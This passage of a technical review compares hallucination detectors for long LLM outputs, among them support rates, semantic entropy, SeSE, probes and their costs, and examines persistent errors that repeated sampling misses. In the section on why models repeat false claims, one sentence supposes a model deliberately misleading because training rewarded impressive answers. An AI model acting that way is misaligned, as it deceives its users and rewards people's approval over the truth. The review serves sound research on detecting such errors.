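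They favour claim size as the explanation, because many atomic claims, such as the one about Katherine Ryan's acting, do not lead to a question with one right answer. In support of this, questions about whole sentences had a higher AUROC than questions about claims in seven of the ten combinations, even though sentences are harder to classify. But they wrote two questions per sentence and only one per claim, so the extra question may have helped. On science and geography, sentence questions had the advantage for only two of the five models.

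Neither study varied the number of questions while keeping the claims fixed. Because the method was performing poorly, Bouchard and colleagues also did not vary the number of answers per question. Claims that make no sense without the surrounding text can't explain much of the gap. Only about 3% of the claims they checked had this problem, and scoring that many at random would lower an AUROC of 0.75 by less than 0.02.

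A third study suggests that semantic entropy can work much better on long text. In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on 7,407 claims from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, about subjects from the *FActScore* biographies and PopQA. They used ten samples per prompt and GPT-5-mini as the judge of entailment. The table shows the methods' AUROCs.

| Score | DeepSeek, *FActScore* | DeepSeek, PopQA | Gemini, *FActScore* | Gemini, PopQA |
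|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.623 | 0.646 |
| Confidence stated afterwards | 0.637 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| P(True) | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.766 | 0.789 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| SeSE | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.859 |

Here semantic entropy does far better than SelfCheckGPT and the model's stated confidence. SelfCheckGPT scores sentences, so its low figures may be partly due to how Zhao and colleagues adapted it to claims. They did not include a plain support rate, so the table doesn't show whether semantic entropy would beat one.

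Their own method, SeSE (semantic structural entropy), starts from the same information as a support rate. It draws a line between a claim and every resampled passage that entails it. An algorithm then sorts the claims and passages into nested groups, looking for the arrangement that describes the graph most compactly. A claim's score adds one term for each group α on the path from the whole graph down to the claim:

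$$\text{SeSE}(c) = -\sum_{\alpha} \frac{g_\alpha}{\text{vol}}\,\log_2 \frac{V_\alpha}{V_{\alpha^-}}$$

Here $g_\alpha$ is the number of lines entering the group from outside. $V_\alpha$ is the number of line ends inside it, $V_{\alpha^-}$ is the same count for the next larger group, and vol is the count for the whole graph. Zhao and colleagues describe a low score as a sign of consistent support.

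However, the formula can make a less supported claim look more reliable. The four Marta Ilves claims and five resampled passages have 15 lines between them, or 30 line ends. Without any intermediate groups, the claim about Tartu has five lines and scores −(5/30) log₂(5/30) = 0.43. The claim about Uppsala has only two lines, but its lower score of 0.26 makes it look more reliable. The published results presumably come from a version that avoids this problem. Anyone implementing the method should test it on a small example first.

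SeSE outscored semantic entropy by 0.01 to 0.06. So the benchmark's gap of 0.08 to 0.16 between support rates and question-based checking may be due in large part to how the researchers asked the questions. The clearest test would be to compare the six-question procedure with support rates on the same atomic claims, then again on the same larger claims.

### Counting model calls and comparisons

Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for the cost of each method. The table applies them to a passage with five sentences and 25 atomic claims, which is close to the average in their data. The figures are for ten resampled passages unless noted, and exclude writing the original passage. Those for self-rated confidence and the 2024 procedure follow from the researchers' prompts.

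| Method | Model calls | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against whole passages | 10 | 50 |
| Sentences against their closest match | 10 | 250 |
| Support rates, five resampled passages | 6 | 125 |
| Support rates, ten resampled passages | 11 | 250 |
| The model's own confidence in each claim | 26 | 0 |
| Graph scores | 31 | about 750 |
| Two questions per sentence | 65 | 50 |
| One question per claim | 176 | 125 |
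| Six questions per claim, as in 2024 | 501 | 450–900 |

Computing support rates takes ten calls to generate the resampled passages and one to extract the claims, then 250 comparisons to check each of the 25 claims against each of the ten passages. Graph scores take 20 more calls to extract and merge the claims from the resampled passages. The merged list is about three times as long as the original, so the number of comparisons roughly triples.

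With one question per claim, each claim takes seven calls: one to write the question, one to generate a reference answer, and five to generate answers to compare with it. A passage with 25 claims therefore takes 175 calls, plus one to extract the claims. The six-question procedure takes 20 calls per claim, or 500 for 25 claims, plus the extraction. But Farquhar and colleagues extract larger claims, so the same passage would yield around ten claims and need about 200 calls.

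The methods differ less in the amount of text the models write than in the number of calls. Ten resampled biographies come to about 900 words. With ten-word questions and three-word answers, asking one question per claim produces about 700 words, and asking six produces about 2,900. But the model also has to process instructions on every call, and Farquhar and colleagues include the preceding text each time. By default, the Gemini 2.5 models also reason before they answer, so even a three-word reply can involve a lot of hidden text.

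Comparisons take little compute with a small NLI model. On one NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor, computing the support rates for a whole dataset took about 2.5 hours, or roughly 20 seconds per passage. Sentence scores took half an hour and graph scores took 7.5 hours. Bouchard and colleagues left out matching each claim with its closest counterpart in every resampled passage because it would have taken too much compute, at about 6,250 comparisons per prompt.

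If a large language model judges entailment, each comparison takes another call. Support rates with ten resampled passages would then take 261 calls in total, not far below the 301 for one question per claim. Using five resampled passages would halve the total for support rates to 131 calls, and sentence scores would need only 60. Filtering out subjective claims beforehand adds 25 calls to any claim-based method if the model labels claims one at a time, as it did in the benchmark.

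In their broader survey, Wang and Zhang rate the cost of semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, LUQ and the graph method as "medium". That may be reasonable for short answers, but the costs vary widely when the methods check a paragraph. Wang and Zhang also compared 24 methods on question answering and found that none was best everywhere, so a ranking from one set of prompts may not hold for another. However, their datasets don't test how well the methods check paragraphs.

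Someone with labelled passages could instead train a small classifier to combine several scores. Chauhan and colleagues combined graph scores, support rates and two measures of the model's own confidence. On rivers and mushrooms, the best combination raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.04 over the support rate alone. On rivers, simple classifiers reached most of their accuracy with about 50 to 100 labelled passages, but each passage has roughly 32 claims, so someone would have to label 1,600 to 3,200 claims.

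The gain in calibration was larger. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, the expected calibration error was 0.13 to 0.20 for support rates and 0.03 to 0.07 for logistic regression, a simple classifier. However, Liu and Wu showed that Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the support rate alone, can also correct much of the rate's calibration error. Platt scaling also needs labelled claims, but it doesn't need the extra calls that graph scores require.

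## Errors that repeated sampling does not reveal

Support rates and semantic entropy measure how stable a model's claims are. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model makes a claim, but they add no information from outside the model. Suppose Marta Ilves was born in Pärnu, but most of the training text about her repeats an old mistake that she was born in Tartu. All five resampled passages name Tartu, so the claim has a support rate of 1.0. If the model also answers "Tartu" every time someone asks where she was born, the entropy is 0, and a hundred more samples would leave both scores unchanged.

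Errors that repeat across samples limit how accurate the unflagged claims can be. Imagine 100 claims, of which 80 are true and stable, 12 are confabulations and 8 are false but stable. With enough samples, a check could flag all 12 confabulations. The other 88 claims would still include the 8 stable errors, so about 91% of them would be true, however many samples the check used.

### Why a model repeats a false claim

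Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, and they state that it does not address three other causes of false output. A model may have learned a mistake from its training text, as with Tartu. It may make systematic reasoning errors. For instance, a model that always counts both the first and the last year would make Ilves's time at university a year too long in every sample. It may also mislead on purpose because training rewarded this. If the people rating its answers preferred impressive biographies, it might credit her with the same invented prize each time.

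Confabulations and stable errors differ partly in degree. If a model gives a wrong year with probability 0.95, five samples will all contain that year 77% of the time, but at least one of fifty samples will contain a different year 92% of the time.

The terminology is also unsettled. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, although Gal is an author of both papers. They call an error a confabulation if no rewording of the question or change of settings produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt. They call it a "semantic illusion" if at least one such change produces the right answer. A model that invents a new date every time confabulates under both papers' definitions.

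### How often false answers persist

Estimates of how common these errors are vary with the definition, the model and the questions. The most direct count comes from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), which sampled ten answers to each SQuAD question from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical.

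Kim and colleagues tested two models of similar size on short factual questions, varying the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. With ten rewordings per question, 36% of the wrong answers were to questions that the model never got right and never expressed doubt about. This share includes questions that drew a different wrong answer each time, so it is not the rate of repeated errors. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, because the model expressed uncertainty at least once on most of these questions. On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining errors.

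A model can also be confidently wrong about something it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. Adding a short introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, made the model get some of them wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

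Resampling repeats the whole prompt, so the introduction influences every sample. Rewording the prompt could expose some of the errors that resampling misses. For 62% of the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues studied, at least one variation produced the right answer.

Whether a model repeats the same error also depends on the subject. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent formats. Accuracy was similar on two of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, at 25% to 30%. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, models tended to choose the same wrong option every time. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, more than half of the answers changed with the format, although overall accuracy barely moved.

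One Med-HALT question asks how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options, the base version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer, while the instruction-tuned version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. They conclude that existing detectors mostly track whether an answer is consistent rather than correct.

### Whether larger models make more of these errors

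Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's temperature-0 answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

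The sampling temperature of 0.5 probably raised the counts. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 and there is only one alternative, it would appear in all 15 samples 21% of the time at T = 1 and 83% of the time at T = 0.5.

A shift towards persistent errors would lower the accuracy of sampling checks even if nothing else changed. AUROC over all false answers is an average of the AUROCs for each type of error, weighted by how common the type is. Suppose a check has an AUROC of 0.9 on errors that vary across samples and 0.5 on errors that persist. Its overall AUROC is 0.85 if 12% of errors persist and 0.70 if half do.

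In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on false claims in long text from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, which fits the tendency of models to invent details that match an earlier mistake. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common as first ones. For the first false claim in a run, average entropy was 0.365 nats in the smallest model and 0.255 in the largest. These averages cover only false claims, so they don't show how well entropy separates false claims from true ones.

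The paper's title exaggerates the problem with larger models. On one set of long answers, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an estimated error rate of 11% at the start of a response, rising to about 28% by the end. The smallest model's error rate rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model's error rate grew faster, but the model was far more accurate throughout.

### Internal activations and second models

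A model's *activations* are the numbers its network computes while processing text. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is true. It needs labelled examples and access to the network, but no resampling. Tan and colleagues compared probes with other methods on four models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs, with each probe trained and tested on the same set of questions.

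| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that persist |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Adding a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The low figures for semantic entropy follow almost directly from how the researchers selected the errors. An answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy, so a true answer's entropy can only equal or exceed it. P(True) and the probes also did worse on persistent errors, which is more informative. Probes trained on one set of questions and tested on the other scored only 0.69 to 0.79.

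In the last row, a second model reads the first model's answer, and another probe uses the second model's activations. This helps because different models tend to make different persistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

Part of the gain comes from using a more capable model. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination with Llama 3.1 70B put 85% of the weight on the larger model. When the second model was Qwen2.5 72B, the best combination did not use the original model's activations. Small second models still helped a little. A 3-billion-parameter Llama raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845.

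Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, test a different internal signal. They suggest that a well-learned fact has support from many parts of the training text, while a memorised error is more fragile. Their method adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question. It then calculates how the final block of the network would have to change to make the same answer more likely, with and without the noise. If g is that change without noise and g′ the change with it, the score is

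$$S = \lVert g \rVert\,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

A high score on Liew and colleagues' method makes an answer suspect. On answers that stayed consistent across five samples, the method's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. But in one of the six tests, the discrete version of semantic entropy came within 0.005 of the new method. Liew and colleagues warn that their score may also flag rare facts that are true, because a model may have memorised them from only a few examples.

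These results are all for short answers. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that signals such as token probability and entropy were no better than guessing at separating true from false claims in long responses. Those signals are computed from the model's output probabilities, so the result does not rule out that probes on its activations could separate them.

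### True claims that look doubtful

Sampling checks also flag true claims, because support rates count omissions as evidence against a claim. If the model names Ilves's thesis supervisor in 10% of passages and always gets the name right, there is a 35% chance that none of ten resampled passages will include the name. With a thousand passages, the support rate would still be about 0.1, lower than the 0.4 for the claim that she studied at Uppsala, even though the Uppsala claim could be false.

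Consistency checks can penalise the subjects that a model has learned most about. Suppose a model can state 40 true facts about a famous chemist and each biography it generates includes ten of them at random. Each fact then has an average support rate of 0.25. If the model can state only 12 facts about an obscure chemist and still includes ten, the average is 0.83. Real biographies are less random, since most include a date of birth, but the effect still applies to minor details.

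Asking about the supervisor directly would avoid the problem, but a direct question with several right answers, such as one about Katherine Ryan's professions, can make a true claim look doubtful.

Some true claims are unstable because the model guessed. Ganesh and colleagues found that only 15% to 20% of answers were consistently correct on the two benchmarks where accuracy was 25% to 30%. Flagging a lucky guess lowers a detector's AUROC, but a reader would probably want the warning. But guessing does not explain every case. Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty among questions the model had previously answered correctly every time.

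### What the labels and test subjects can show

The Wikipedia-based labels in the benchmark by Bouchard and colleagues mark some true claims as false, which can move AUROC in either direction. Suppose a check has a true AUROC of 0.80, but a quarter of the claims labelled false are really true. If those claims score like other true claims, the measured AUROC falls to 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.725. If they are minor details that look more suspect than 90% of other true claims, the measured AUROC rises to 0.825.

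Labels from Wikipedia can also hide persistent errors. Models learn from Wikipedia, so if an article gives the wrong birthplace, the model may repeat it in every sample. The consistency check would then miss the error, and a grader using the same article would mark the birthplace as true.

Short answers are easier to label. When Tan and colleagues reviewed 300 of their automatic labels by hand, they disagreed with one. But studies don't always measure the same thing. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) that some papers require an exact match with a reference answer and others accept any answer with the same meaning, yet researchers compare the results directly.

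Most tests on long text use biographies, often of people little has been written about. A model has to guess many of the dates and places in these biographies, and sampling detects the resulting errors well. Misconceptions about health or history may be more stable across samples, as the TruthfulQA results suggest, so accuracy on biographies could overstate how well a check works on those subjects. Some researchers test a wider range of subjects. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which trains probes for long text, includes medical prompts and mathematics problems.

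Most of the studies of persistent errors also used models that are old as of December 2026, namely Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma or Mistral models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. If newer models have lost more of their varying errors than their persistent ones, as larger models did in the study by Tan and colleagues, the published figures overstate the share of newer models' errors that repeated sampling reveals.

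### Whether post-training makes samples more alike

*Post-training* is the training that follows once a model has learned to imitate text. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If post-training makes samples more alike, a false claim is more likely to appear in all of them.

A model that gives the year 1931 a probability of 0.6 will repeat it in all five of five samples 8% of the time. If post-training sharpened the model's probabilities as much as halving the temperature does, that figure would rise to 37%. The increased agreement is useful if 1931 is correct, but otherwise it hides the error.

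*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts on theoretical grounds that a model's probabilities over meanings will be calibrated after ordinary pretraining if the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. The prediction does not cover RL, which uses a different training objective. Step-by-step reasoning can break the condition, because the answer then depends on reasoning that the model has not yet written.

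Several experiments found less variety in the outputs of post-trained models. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), entropy fell steadily during RL and the sampled outputs became more similar. *BODHI* (2026) sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 starting points and found that continuations from RL-trained models varied less in meaning. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than base models did, and variety generally fell further as the tuned models got larger.

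Other results are more favourable. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that the same increase in token-level uncertainty added nearly three times as much variety of meaning in fine-tuned models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that RL reduced variety in one line of models. In another line, which had been trained to reason step by step and had already lost much of its variety, RL increased variety on most tasks. Post-trained models also still made logically distinct claims. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether GRPO, a widely used RL method, raises or lowers token entropy.

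These experiments mostly used stories, mazes, code or reasoning problems. A model that writes similar stories might still vary a birth year it hasn't learned. The comparison by Simhi and colleagues is closer to fact-checking. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This suggests that instruction tuning can make false answers more stable, at least in small models.

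With models that reason before answering, samples can also agree on the answer but not on the steps. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues altered ten sampled solutions per problem in two tests. FORCE replaced every final answer with the correct one and left the reasoning unchanged, and REMOVE deleted the steps that stated the answer. The hallucination detectors still had to identify which of the original responses were wrong.

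Under FORCE, a score based on semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 for all five models on all four benchmarks, as expected, because it compares only final answers and these were now all the same. A score that used NLI to look for contradictions between the texts kept an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 on mathematics problems, but was close to chance or below it on graduate-level science questions. On the science questions, a simple score based on features such as hedging, question marks and step length had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.74.

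A check that compares only conclusions cannot find a false step in the reasoning. Zollicoffer and colleagues used only problems with a fixed answer, and they note that open-ended text would need different tests.
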